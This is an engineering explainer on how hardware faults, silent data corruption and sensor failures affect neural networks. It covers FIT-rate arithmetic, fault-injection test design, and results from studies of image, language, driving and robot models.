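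In orbit there is no atmosphere to absorb radiation, so protons and heavier nuclei strike the chip directly. A low orbit near the equator gets the most protection from Earth's magnetic field, except over the South Atlantic, where the inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground. Strikes are more frequent in polar orbits and in orbits that pass through the belts. The FMEA also needs new rows for space, because the accumulated dose gradually degrades transistors, and a single particle can start a short circuit that destroys the chip unless the power is cut quickly.

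### From FIT to flips in a fleet

Failures in time (FIT) is the number of events expected in one billion device-hours. It exists because the hourly rates are inconveniently small. For memory, makers give the rate per megabit:

flips per hour = megabits × FIT per megabit ÷ 1,000,000,000

The weights of the example network take up 200 megabits. At an assumed 500 FIT per megabit, its unprotected weight memory has a rate of 100,000 FIT, or one flip in 10,000 hours. A vehicle that runs around the clock would average one flip every 14 months or nearly so, and a fleet of 10,000 such vehicles would average one flip an hour.

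If flips are independent and average one per 10,000 hours, a vehicle has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 hours without one. Its chance of a flip during an eight-hour shift is about 0.08 per cent.

These estimates scale with the assumed rate of 500 FIT per megabit. At 50 FIT per megabit, the same fleet would have one flip every ten hours, and at 5,000 it would have ten an hour. The solar-storm estimate of 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte equals 7.5 million FIT per megabit, which is 15,000 times the assumed rate, although altitude explains a factor of several hundred.

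For many current chips, 500 is probably too high. *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* compares generations of on-chip memory with a 40-nanometre process and shows the rate per bit falling overall. The decline isn't steady, because although Narasimham and colleagues measured a lower rate at 3 nanometres than at 5, the rate had risen from 7 to 5. These are relative trends for static memory (SRAM), the fast kind inside a processor. A 25-megabyte network may instead be stored in separate dynamic memory (DRAM) chips, which have different cells and rates. An engineer should replace the 500 with the manufacturer's measured rate for the exact part and voltage.

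The result is also a count of raw flips, most of which may do no harm. AMD assumes that one flip in 20 affects the function of a typical design on its programmable chips, but that share does not apply to a neural network's weights.

An engineer can add the FIT rates of independent parts. Dividing by a billion assumes that the rate stays constant over time and is the same for every device of a type. This is reasonable for faults caused by radiation, but wrong for flash memory, which wears out, and badly wrong for processors that left the factory with a defect.

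### Processors that calculate wrongly

Some processors pass the manufacturer's tests and then return wrong results without an error message. Two reports in 2021, from Google and Meta, brought this to wide attention. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) called the affected processor cores "mercurial" and reported a few per several thousand machines. Meta ran a large library of tests across its servers and reported hundreds of such processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. Wang and colleagues quote both figures and suggest that the companies may have had business reasons for leaving them vague.

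Their study of Alibaba gave the first precise rate from a large fleet. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures from Google. Newer figures also come from a Meta blog post (2025) and from Vavelidou and colleagues, who worked at Google and Stanford. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds figures from ByteDance for graphics processors used to train language models.

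| Source | Devices | How they found the faulty ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1 million Alibaba processors from one manufacturer | 633 of the manufacturer's test programs, over 32 months | 361 per million |
| Mitra and colleagues, 2025 | Google's fleet, 11 computing platforms from several vendors | Realistic workloads run on chips that had already caused trouble | About 1,000 per million (318 to 1,857 by platform) |
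| Meta, 2025 | Meta's fleet, size not stated | Scheduled tests, short tests during normal work, analysis of software exceptions | About 1,000 per million |
| Vavelidou and colleagues, 2026 | Over 3,000 suspect or known defective servers from a Google fleet of several million | Programs that repeat instructions and compare the results | 100 defective servers, which is not a fleet rate |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | ByteDance GPUs, number not stated | Replays of real training work, investigation of failed training jobs | 23 confirmed defective GPUs, no rate |

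"One in a thousand" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rate of defective processors varied more than a hundredfold among Alibaba's designs, from about 8 to 929 per million. Mitra and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because a test can detect only the defects it triggers. In part of Alibaba's fleet, 560 of the 633 tests never detected a defect.

The estimate depends on how often faulty chips err as well as how many there are. Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking on known defective processors, or about one every 1,220 hours. At one defective chip per thousand, a fleet of 10,000 devices would contain ten and produce roughly one wrong output every five days. That is far less than one memory flip an hour, but a memory flip may never affect anything, whereas these errors have already reached a program's output. They also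 come repeatedly from the same ten devices.

A second calculation gives a rate of similar size. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's experience of training on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and 1.4 per cent of the failures were silent corruption in a GPU. This works out at one recognised case about every 200 hours, or about 300 per billion GPU-hours, compared with 820 from Google's numbers, averaged over good and bad chips. The agreement may be partly luck, because Meta's figure is based on incidents that engineers traced during training and Google's on wrong answers in tests.

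Meta also compares its figure of one device in a thousand with one in a million for soft errors. The soft-error figure does not contradict the example memory's 100,000 FIT, because Meta gives no period for either of its figures and describes the soft-error rate as one that the industry had "reduced", whereas the example memory has no protection.

Defective chips are hard to detect because they are inconsistent. Vavelidou and colleagues showed that a chip can execute the same instruction twice on the same numbers within one program and get different results, depending on what it has just been doing. Of the defective servers they analysed, only one failed when they tested a single instruction in isolation. At ByteDance, some defective GPUs repeated their error in every replay of the same work, while others repeated it in as few as one in 100 million replays. Temperature readings and memory-error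 counts looked normal on the defective GPUs, and standard synthetic tests missed more than 60 per cent of them.

The studies disagree about when faults appear. Alibaba found 90 per cent of its faulty processors before they went into service, but ByteDance found only a quarter of its 23 faulty GPUs by then, and 40 per cent appeared around a year after installation. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late cases to gradual changes in electrical resistance under heavy use. Mitra and colleagues describe Google's cases as early-life failures and do not expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause, because the chips fail long before the end of their planned lives. The two explanations may differ partly in their labels, as a weak chip that deteriorates in its first year fits both. ByteDance's late cases also amount to only nine GPUs, and a rare error can exist for months before anyone finds it. Whatever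 the cause, a chip that passes its factory test can still turn out to be faulty in service.

All of these chips work in data centres. A vehicle's processor may be slower and more thoroughly tested, which should help, but it also gets hotter, and nobody compares it with thousands of others. None of these studies measures the net effect of these differences, so the estimate of ten defective vehicles in a fleet of 10,000 is an extrapolation.

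### How the detection score decides the ranking

Mercolli and colleagues score hardware failure very differently. Their example is a program that looks for tumours in medical scans, and a physician interprets its output. They consider hardware failure rare (O = 1) and almost certain to be noticed (D = 1), with delayed treatment as the likely harm (S = 5). The risk priority number is 5, the lowest of the twelve in their table. The highest is 240 (3 × 8 × 10), for a model that lacks robustness.

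The occurrence score of O = 1, which on this scale means a frequency below 0.01 per cent, is easier to defend than the fleet studies might suggest. One in a thousand, or 0.1 per cent, is the share of chips that are defective, whereas the score depends on the share of scans that go wrong. If a defective chip errs once in 1,220 hours and each scan takes a minute of computing, about one scan in 73,000 goes wrong on that machine, well under the limit. This score would be harder to defend if the program often triggered the defect. In just over half of the failing combinations of processor and test that Wang and colleagues measured, errors occurred more than once a minute.

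The detection score (D) is the weak point. D = 1 requires that at least 99 per cent of failures are noticed (the paper prints "0.99%", apparently a slip), and D = 10 means that at most 20 per cent are. A scanner computer that will not start fits D = 1, but a processor that returns a wrong number without an error message may well fit D = 10. Judging by Google's figures, both kinds of failure appear to be common. About 5,000 defective chips per million got past the manufacturers' tests, and some 1,000 of those corrupted data silently. Most defective chips do reveal themselves, as Mercolli and colleagues assume, but about one in five does not, which is far too many for a score of 1.

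Changing only D from 1 to 10 raises the product for hardware failure from 5 to 50 and moves it from last place to fifth. The severity score, S, should then change too, because the harm is a delay only if somebody notices the failure. A tumour missing from the output does the same harm whether the cause is a weak model or a faulty chip, so S becomes 8 and the product becomes 80.

A physician who examines the scan independently could catch some of these errors. Mercolli and colleagues give a D of only 2 to misinterpretations caused by faulty AI output, presumably for that reason. With a D of 2, silent hardware errors would drop back to 1 × 8 × 2 = 16. In the delivery vehicle, no person checks the network's output before it reaches the brakes, so the "wrong sum" row has to keep a D of 10 until the engineers add a check and show that it works.

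## Measuring what a fault does to a neural network

A weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if its top exponent bit flips, but changes by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸ if its lowest fraction bit flips. The first flip can ruin the network's output, while the second makes no practical difference. The raw rate of 100,000 FIT for the delivery vehicle's weight memory counts both equally, so an engineer still has to find out what share of flips does harm.

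### One flipped bit in different number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, but in powers of two. In the 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and 23 give the fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the exponent's top bit changes it to 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷.

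The result also depends on the weight's old value. A weight of 2 has the stored exponent 10000000, so flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 0. The same flip turns a weight of 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), a code for invalid results, and any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. But most trained weights are well below 1 in size, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it usually makes them enormous.

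The example network stores its weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. Each integer lies between −128 and 127, and the software multiplies it by a fixed step to get the weight. With a step of 1/128, the integer 64 represents 0.5. Flipping its top bit gives −64, or −0.5, which is wrong but still within the normal range for a weight.

| Format | Exponent bits | 0.5 after its top exponent bit flips | Change if the lowest bit flips |
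|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| float16 | 5 | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| 8-bit integer, step 1/128 | None | −0.5 (top bit) | 0.008 |

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports experiments on language models that are consistent with this arithmetic. The models recovered best from bit flips in integers, followed by float16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. The last two formats have the same range, but a random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit in bfloat16, compared with 1 in 32 in a 32-bit float.

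A format with more range than the network needs has bits that can only produce absurd values. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, compare two 32-bit formats, one with 21 bits for the whole-number part and one with five. Flips in the first were 260 times as likely to corrupt the network's answer. (The paper calls both formats floating-point at that point, but its own list of formats shows that they are fixed-point.)

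Even an 8-bit network uses some wider numbers. The chip adds up thousands of products in 32-bit registers, and flipping one of the highest bits in such a sum causes a much larger error than flipping any bit in a weight.

### How a network masks or spreads the error

An error in a weight may be removed before it reaches the network's output. The chip multiplies the weight by an input value, and if that value is zero the error disappears. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so an error that makes a negative sum more negative has no effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, which discards errors in the others. ReLU and max pooling are much better at removing errors that lower a value than errors that raise it, and a value of 10³⁸ passes through both unchanged.

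Accelerators with 8-bit memory also mask errors when they convert a 32-bit sum back to eight bits. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* describes how the chip shifts the sum to the right, which drops its lowest bits, and then clips the result. The shift may completely remove the effect of a flip in a low bit, and clipping prevents a flip in a high bit from pushing the output beyond 127 or −128.

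Normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a typical size, can both limit an error and spread it. Suppose a layer holds 1,024 values of size 1, and a fault turns one of them into 32,768. If the network divides all of them by their root mean square, which is now 1,024, the wrong value shrinks to 32. The 1,023 correct values shrink to about 0.001, so most of the information in the layer is lost.

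In the networks that Li and colleagues tested, normalisation did more good than harm. AlexNet and CaffeNet, two older image classifiers, normalise the output of their first two layers, and faults in early layers changed the answer less often than faults in late ones. A third network, NiN, has no normalisation, and its layers were all about equally sensitive to faults.

How far an error spreads also depends on how often the chip reads the wrong value. In an image network, a small filter slides across the picture. If it stops at 112 × 112 positions, the chip uses each of the filter's weights 12,544 times per image. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), the original study behind the 2025 paper, found that some buffers for reused data could raise an accelerator's overall failure rate more than a hundredfold.

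A flipped weight stays in use until the next reload. If it flips at the start of a vehicle's eight-hour shift, it distorts the processing of 864,000 images at 30 frames a second. The network may still give the right answer for most of them, but the vehicle may eventually meet a scene in which the flipped weight causes a wrong one.

### Designing a fault-injection test

Nobody can predict from the design alone how these effects combine, so engineers measure them by fault injection. They deliberately introduce a fault, run the system and compare the result with a fault-free run. Yu, Tan and colleagues advise using reports of past failures to help choose the faults (*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, 2024).

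The engineer first chooses a fault model, which defines what goes wrong and for how long. For the vehicle's weight memory, a suitable model is one flipped bit that stays wrong until the weights are next reloaded. The engineer then chooses the level at which to introduce the fault.

| Level | What the engineer does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Changes a weight or an intermediate value in the program | Fast, and needs no details of the chip | Cannot reach the chip's control logic |
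| Instruction | Changes a register while a real processor runs the program | The error spreads through real instructions | Covers only what instructions can change |
| Circuit simulation | Changes a signal or gate in a model of the chip | Shows every signal | Slow, and needs the chip's design |
| Particle beam | Irradiates the real chip | Produces real faults in every part | Expensive, and shows little of what happens inside |

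The level at which researchers inject faults often depends on how long the experiment would take. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injects them at the instruction level because circuit simulation would be too slow for training a language model and faults injected in software would not spread realistically. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) also works at the instruction level and extends an existing tool to allow several faults in one run.

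If the engineer then picks the fault locations at random from all 200 million bits, the share of faults that are harmful in the test is an estimate of the harmful share in service. Testing only the top bits would find weak points sooner but would overstate the harmful share in service.

The result can depend heavily on how harm is defined. In one of the networks in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, almost 18 per cent of flips in the pooling registers changed the output numbers, but hardly any changed the chosen class. For the delivery vehicle, a fault could reasonably count as harmful if the corrupted network misses at least one pedestrian whom the intact network detects in a fixed set of test scenes. Because a corrupted weight stays corrupted, each trial should run the whole set, not just one image.

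The measured effect of a fault also depends on whether the test compares the faulty output with the correct answer or with the fault-free output. Huang and colleagues used correct answers and found that faults had little measurable effect on tasks where the models were close to guessing. In such tasks, a fault may change many of a model's answers without lowering its accuracy much. Huang and colleagues also turned off the random sampling that language models normally use to choose words, because it can make two runs differ even without a fault.

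### How many trials are enough

Suppose a fraction p of all possible flips is harmful. If an engineer tries n of them at random, the harmful share will vary from test to test with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin of error e is this number times t, which is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

e = t × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of trials:

n = t² × p(1 − p)/e²

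The engineer does not know p before the test, but setting p to 0.5 always gives a large enough sample, because p(1 − p) is largest there. For a margin of error of one percentage point, n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.01² = 9,604.

The formula leaves out the size of the network because it assumes that there are far more possible faults than trials. For 200 million bits, the exact correction for size reduces the number of trials needed by less than one. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) calculates its margins of error this way, following a method that Leveugle and colleagues published in 2009. Its 5,908 runs on a complete chip design give a margin of ±1.27 percentage points.

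Suppose 96 of the 9,604 trials on the vehicle's network are harmful. That is 1.0 per cent, and putting p = 0.01 into the formula for e gives a margin of ±0.2 percentage points. About 1,000 of the 100,000 FIT of raw flips would then be harmful, with a range of 800 to 1,200 FIT. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running continuously would have one harmful flip about every 100 hours. The range accounts for sampling error in the test, but not for uncertainty in the assumed raw rate.

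Rarer harm takes more trials to measure. If n trials produce no harmful outcome, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of harmful outcomes is below roughly 3/n. Showing that harmful flips stay below 10 FIT would require showing that this share is under 0.01 per cent, which takes about 30,000 trials without a harmful result.

The number of trials also grows if the engineer wants to know which parts of the network are sensitive. A separate estimate for each of eight bit positions in each of 50 layers would take 400 samples of 9,604 trials each, or about 3.8 million trials in total.

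### Using the stored values to save trials

Many of those trials would be wasted, because their outcome is almost certain in advance. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use the fact that a flip's effect depends on the old value. For each layer and bit position, their method records which values occur and splits them into intervals within which a flip causes a similar numerical change. It then gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the size of the change, without running the network on any faults. The number of trials in an interval is proportional to

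W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is how often values in that interval occur. The square root is largest for r = 0.5 and falls to zero for r = 0 or 1, so most trials go to common values with an uncertain outcome. The final estimate weights the result from each interval by W, which prevents this uneven sampling from distorting the average.

Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on ResNet8, an image network small enough to test every fault in a defined set of about 9.4 million. TreeFI needed 34,934 trials and 28 minutes, whereas an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 trials and more than seven hours. Both stayed within the intended margin of one point, and TreeFI's error was smaller. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, TreeFI needed up to 72.1 times fewer trials than the earlier method, but the researchers had no complete test to check its results against.

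The savings depend on a sensible risk score. Of 88 settings for the score tested on ResNet8, 28 gave at least one estimate outside the margin, mostly because they concentrated the trials too heavily.

The savings would probably be smaller for the delivery vehicle. All the tests used 32-bit floats, in which flipping the same bit can turn one value into 10³⁸ and another into zero. In an 8-bit integer, flipping a given bit always changes the number by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the old value, so there is less variation and the method can save less. Even with 32-bit floats, the method saved less on weights (a factor of 11.2 on average) than on intermediate values (44.9), because weights vary less.

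### Experiments on image networks

Li and colleagues were among the first to inject faults into accelerators running real neural networks. In a 2017 study, they simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers and flipped 3,000 random bits in each of its components, one per run. Flips in the high exponent bits often changed the network's top answer, while flips in the sign and the fraction rarely did. In one example, a flip caused a network to classify a truck as a bird. A year later, Reagen and colleagues published Ares, a framework they used to study how an accelerator's design affects a network's resilience.

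In the 2017 tests, 1.6 per cent of bit flips changed NiN's answer when it used 32-bit floats, and 0.28 per cent when it used float16. In 2025, Li and colleagues listed rates for other image networks from several studies, most of them between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The studies injected faults at different points in the hardware or software, so small differences between the networks mean little.

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* simulates an 8-bit accelerator at circuit level, which makes it closer to the case of the delivery vehicle. Each run flipped one bit in a random register at a random moment, and the paper compares the class the network chose with that of a fault-free run. Flips in 8-bit registers, including those that hold the weights, almost never changed the class, but flips in the 32-bit sums often did, especially in the accumulator, which holds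 its value the longest.

| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Flips that changed the class, in the most sensitive register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet | Small colour photographs | 70.8% | Up to 30% |

The paper attributes the tenfold difference between the first two networks to LeNet's greater redundancy, and the increase for photographs to lower accuracy, since a small disturbance can change an answer the network is unsure of. That is plausible, but the photographs are also a harder task, and testing one network on two tasks cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, the same chip gave very different results with different networks, so the vehicle's engineer would learn very little from a sensitivity figure in a chip's data sheet.

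### Language models and robots

Huang and colleagues tested three language models with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights on 13 tasks. The models used float16, and each trial contained a single bit flip, either in a calculation or in a stored weight. In multiple-choice tasks, a flip in a calculation did the most damage while the model was producing the first word, which usually decides the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent. In programming tasks, where the answer is long, flips in weights did more damage than flips in calculations because the model used the wrong weight for every later word. One of the models sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a fault.

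Flipping the top exponent bit again did the most damage. It reduced the accuracy of Phi, a Microsoft model, on the yes-or-no questions to 62.8 per cent, while flips in other positions left accuracy between 80.5 and 92.9 per cent. The individual figures are probably noisy, since 92.9 per cent is well above Phi's fault-free accuracy of 84.0 per cent, but the gap for the top bit is large and appeared in all three models. If a flip produces a NaN or an infinity, the damage can spread further. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* describes how such values pass through attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different words.

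Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network behind these models, correct some errors by themselves, because faults in early layers did less damage than faults in the last three or four. The difference is small. On a set of science questions, Phi scored 85.2 per cent without faults, about 81 to 82 per cent with a fault in one of the first 29 layers, and just over 80 per cent with a fault in one of the last three. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when nearly the whole network remained to correct the error.

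The researchers also found that, in the last block, the layer that compresses data back to a smaller size was the most sensitive part and the layer that expands it was the least sensitive. They suggest that expansion averages errors out while compression concentrates them. The layers' positions may explain part of the difference, because an error in the expanding layer must still pass through an activation function and the compressing layer, while an error in the compressing layer's output goes almost directly into the network's answer.

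A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each word, and many weight faults had no effect because they hit a part not in use. The router that selects the parts was very sensitive to faults, but it holds less than 0.1 per cent of the weights.

Robots complicate the measurement because each output changes what the model sees next. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It describes experiments that locked one of a robot's joints for a number of steps, released it, and let the model try to finish the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot succeeded, even though the joint worked again after its release. A locked joint is a different fault from a bit flip, but a wrong weight could also drive a robot into a position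 that the model's training did not cover. A fault test for a robot should therefore continue to the end of the task, even after the computed values are correct again.

*CREATE* (2026) studies the arithmetic errors that appear when engineers lower a chip's voltage to save power. It covers both the planner, which chooses the steps of a robot's task, and the controller, which carries them out. Attackers can also flip bits, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in robot models the damage is concentrated in the part that generates movements.

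### Whether networks tolerate faults by themselves

Li and colleagues found that roughly 98 to 99.9 per cent of injected faults did not change a neural network's answer. This partly supports what they say researchers widely believed before 2017, that neural networks were largely resilient to soft errors because they tolerate small disturbances. But Li and colleagues reject that belief because a single fault can still be dangerous.

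Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on the number of faults. Li and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT for soft errors across a car's entire main chip under the strictest level of the ISO 26262 safety standard. At a raw flip rate of 100,000 FIT, a network would have to mask 99.99 per cent of flips to meet this limit. The most tolerant network for which they give a figure fails to mask 0.092 per cent, which is about nine times the limit. If the raw rate were ten times lower, that network would just meet the limit and most of the others would not. These shares come from faults in registers and intermediate values, so they are only a rough guide for stored weights.

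Networks tolerate errors best when the errors are small and bounded. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, set growing numbers of weights to zero in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. This is a mild error, since pruning also removes weights. With 40 per cent of the weights at zero, the network still recognised 70 per cent of the digits on average. At 80 per cent, its accuracy was close to chance. By comparison, flipping a single exponent bit can ruin a floating-point network.

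The five runs averaged 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 31 points, so at least one run must have ended below 50 per cent while others stayed close to normal. Which weights failed evidently mattered as much as how many. A fleet's average tolerance of faults is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in one vehicle.

Dangarikar and Merkel found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered to fool it, made the network more sensitive to zeroed weights. The effect became clear once more than 20 per cent of the weights had failed. So an engineer who retrains a network to resist attacks should repeat the fault test, even if the hardware stays the same.

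The evidence supports some confidence in the delivery vehicle's 8-bit weights and much less in its 32-bit sums, but it does not justify skipping the test.

### What software injection misses

A software test changes a number and lets the program continue, but a real fault in a processor can stop the program or change thousands of numbers at once. Tung, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA and two universities measured this difference for a data-centre graphics processor in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They simulated the chip gate by gate, held one signal at a time permanently at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small programs. The simulations took more than three million hours of computing time.

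About 28,000 faults caused a hang or an error that the chip detected, and about 25,000 silently corrupted the result. A software test that only changes numbers would have missed all the hangs and detected errors.

The silent errors also differed from the single flipped bits used in most software tests. Just over half of the wrong values were zeros. The paper attributes this to faults in control logic that prevent a calculation from running, so the output memory keeps its initial zeros. In a vehicle that reuses the same memory for every image, the same fault might leave the previous image's results in place, which would be harder to notice.

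Another 48 per cent of the wrong values were ordinary numbers with flipped bits. Fewer than 40 per cent of these had only one flipped bit, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 72 to 98 per cent for Alibaba's processors. Only about 1 per cent of the wrong values were NaNs or infinities, so a program that checks only for those would miss nearly all of the wrong values.

The wrong values often appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because the chip processes data in groups that share circuits. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of the output of one of the chip's processing blocks. When this many values are wrong, masking that depends on thousands of correct neighbours outweighing one wrong value is unlikely to help much.

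Software tests can overstate the harm a fault does as well as understate it. Tung and colleagues found that faults flipped exponent bits less often than fraction bits, but most software tests choose all bit positions with equal probability and so produce too many exponent flips, which are the most harmful. They propose basing the type, number and spacing of errors in software tests on circuit-level measurements like theirs. This would keep the speed of software injection, but their measurements apply to one chip design and to permanent faults, and their small test programs were not complete neural networks.

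Common memory protection corrects only one flipped bit per memory word, so Huang and colleagues also tested two flips in the same weight. Averaged over all 13 tasks, Phi scored 65.5 per cent without faults, 64.0 per cent with one flip and 61.9 per cent with two. The second flip more than doubled the loss, from 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, though the researchers call the further drop slight.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested a chip design from Belle II, a particle physics experiment. The design uses a graph neural network, which works on connected points instead of a grid of pixels, to help decide within millionths of a second which collisions to record. The network accounts for only 55 per cent of the design's 211,245 signals. The rest belong to the parts that prepare the data, process the results and send them on.

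Researchers injected 1,442,840 single-bit upsets and looked for three kinds of failure: a stage that stopped for good, a run that did not finish in time, and output that the next computer could not read. They did not check whether the network's answers were right. Nearly every run on the full design failed, but each run contained about 56 upsets, far more than the detector would produce, so this result is a poor guide to the real failure rate. The average time to failure is more useful. It was 44.1 microseconds with one upset every 1.846 microseconds, so the design survived about 24 upsets on average before it stopped or produced unreadable output.

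The result also depended on where failures were monitored. Monitoring only the final output and a built-in timer in the network made the average time to failure appear to be 110.4 microseconds, because a stall in an early stage took time to become visible there. Monitoring the connections between stages revealed the same stalls much sooner.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a review of 139 papers on the reliability of neural networks, which found that most focus on silent corruption and neglect hangs and crashes. They also cite an experiment on a similar type of chip in which stalls, timeouts and early exits were more common than losses of accuracy.

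Software injection is still a reasonable method for the vehicle's weight memory, because a flipped memory bit changes one number. The resulting 1,000 FIT covers only that memory. For a halted processor or a wrong sum, the engineer needs circuit-level results from the chip's maker or a particle-beam test, and has to add those rates separately.

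## Checking sensor data for damage, delay and loss

Even with intact weights and an undamaged processor, a network gives wrong answers if its camera sends faulty images. The delivery vehicle needs software that checks every reading before the network or the controller uses it, because some readings will be wrong and others will be correct but arrive too late to use.

### How sensors fail

| Sensor | Common faults | What the software receives |
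|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mud or water on the lens, dead pixels, frozen output | A blind patch, fixed dots, or the same image again |
| Lidar | Dirty window, failed laser, dust in the air | A missing wedge, fewer lines of points, or false points close by |
| Radar | Ice on the cover, interference, reflections off metal | A shorter range, or objects that do not exist |
| Inertial sensor (measures acceleration and rotation) | Bias, drift with temperature, strong vibration | A small error that looks like real motion |
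| Contact sensor | Stuck switch, broken wire | A constant "touching" or "not touching" |

A bias is a constant error, and drift is an error that changes slowly. Both can be tiny in a single inertial reading, but the error grows because the software adds up accelerations to get speed and speeds to get position. An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten.

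Any sensor can also lose its calibration, the stored relation between its readings and the outside world. For example, vibration can turn the sensor slightly on its mount.

Some faults affect a whole frame and others only part of it. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight camera faults and five lidar faults, including faults of both kinds. Blackout and drifting colour calibration change every pixel, whereas mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view leaves the rest of the frame usable. Software that discards all of a sensor's data because of a muddy patch also loses the lanes and obstacles that the sensor still detects.

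### Why a network answers confidently on damaged input

A classifier usually converts its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, "pedestrian" and "clear", and a difference d between their raw scores:

share for "clear" = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

If d is 5, the network reports "clear" with 99.3 per cent confidence. There is no value of d that indicates a blind camera. If every pixel is black, the output depends only on constants learned in training, so the network gives the same answer whatever is on the road. That answer may well be "clear", because most of the road scenes used in training probably had nobody in the way.

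The percentage rises with the distance d from the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. Steimers and Schneider point out that this distance indicates reliability only where the network had plenty of training examples. Elsewhere there was little data to fix the position of the boundary, so a large distance is not a sign of reliability. Images taken through a cracked or muddy lens often fall into such a region, and a high percentage then doesn't show that the input was good.

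### Tests with missing and damaged sensors

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested driving networks that combine cameras with lidar. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed objects and false detections. One network, BEVFusion-MIT, scored 66.9 with all sensors working, 41.2 with the lidar reduced to four beams, 20.2 with a narrowed lidar view and 0.0 with no lidar. It still scored 56.2 with lidar but none of its six camera views.

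When the lidar failed, all seven ordinary camera-and-lidar networks in the comparison scored 0.0 or 0.1, even though their cameras still worked. A camera-only network scored 32.6 on the same data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to over-reliance on lidar during training, and partly to bad lidar data contaminating the internal map in which these networks combine their sensor data.

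*MSC-Bench* (2025) tested ten driving networks under 16 types of corruption and reports that faults affecting both sensors at once, such as lost frames, can be particularly damaging.

Accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to what the vehicle will do. For *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a Volkswagen Passat along a public street at 20 km/h while software altered its camera images or lidar points. The car did not complete the route at any of the three strengths of one kind of lidar noise, although that noise left an average of 96.5 per cent of detections in place on recorded data. Randomly thinning the lidar points removed about a quarter of detections on recorded data, but the car finished the route even at the highest strength. One camera filter caused only a small average steering error on recorded data, but the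 drive ended in a collision after 96 per cent of the route.

Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detections of vehicles disappear and reappear from one frame to the next, and they suggest that even a brief gap in detection can cause a collision. They made only 119 runs on the road, spread over dozens of alterations, so any single result may be due to chance. But the mismatch appears with both sensors and in both directions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

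For robots, a frozen image is often worse than no image. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two models that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. The table shows how one of them, π0.5, performed in simulation when the robot's wrist camera failed at the start of a task.

| Share of runs | Working camera | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
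| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Another object moved by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
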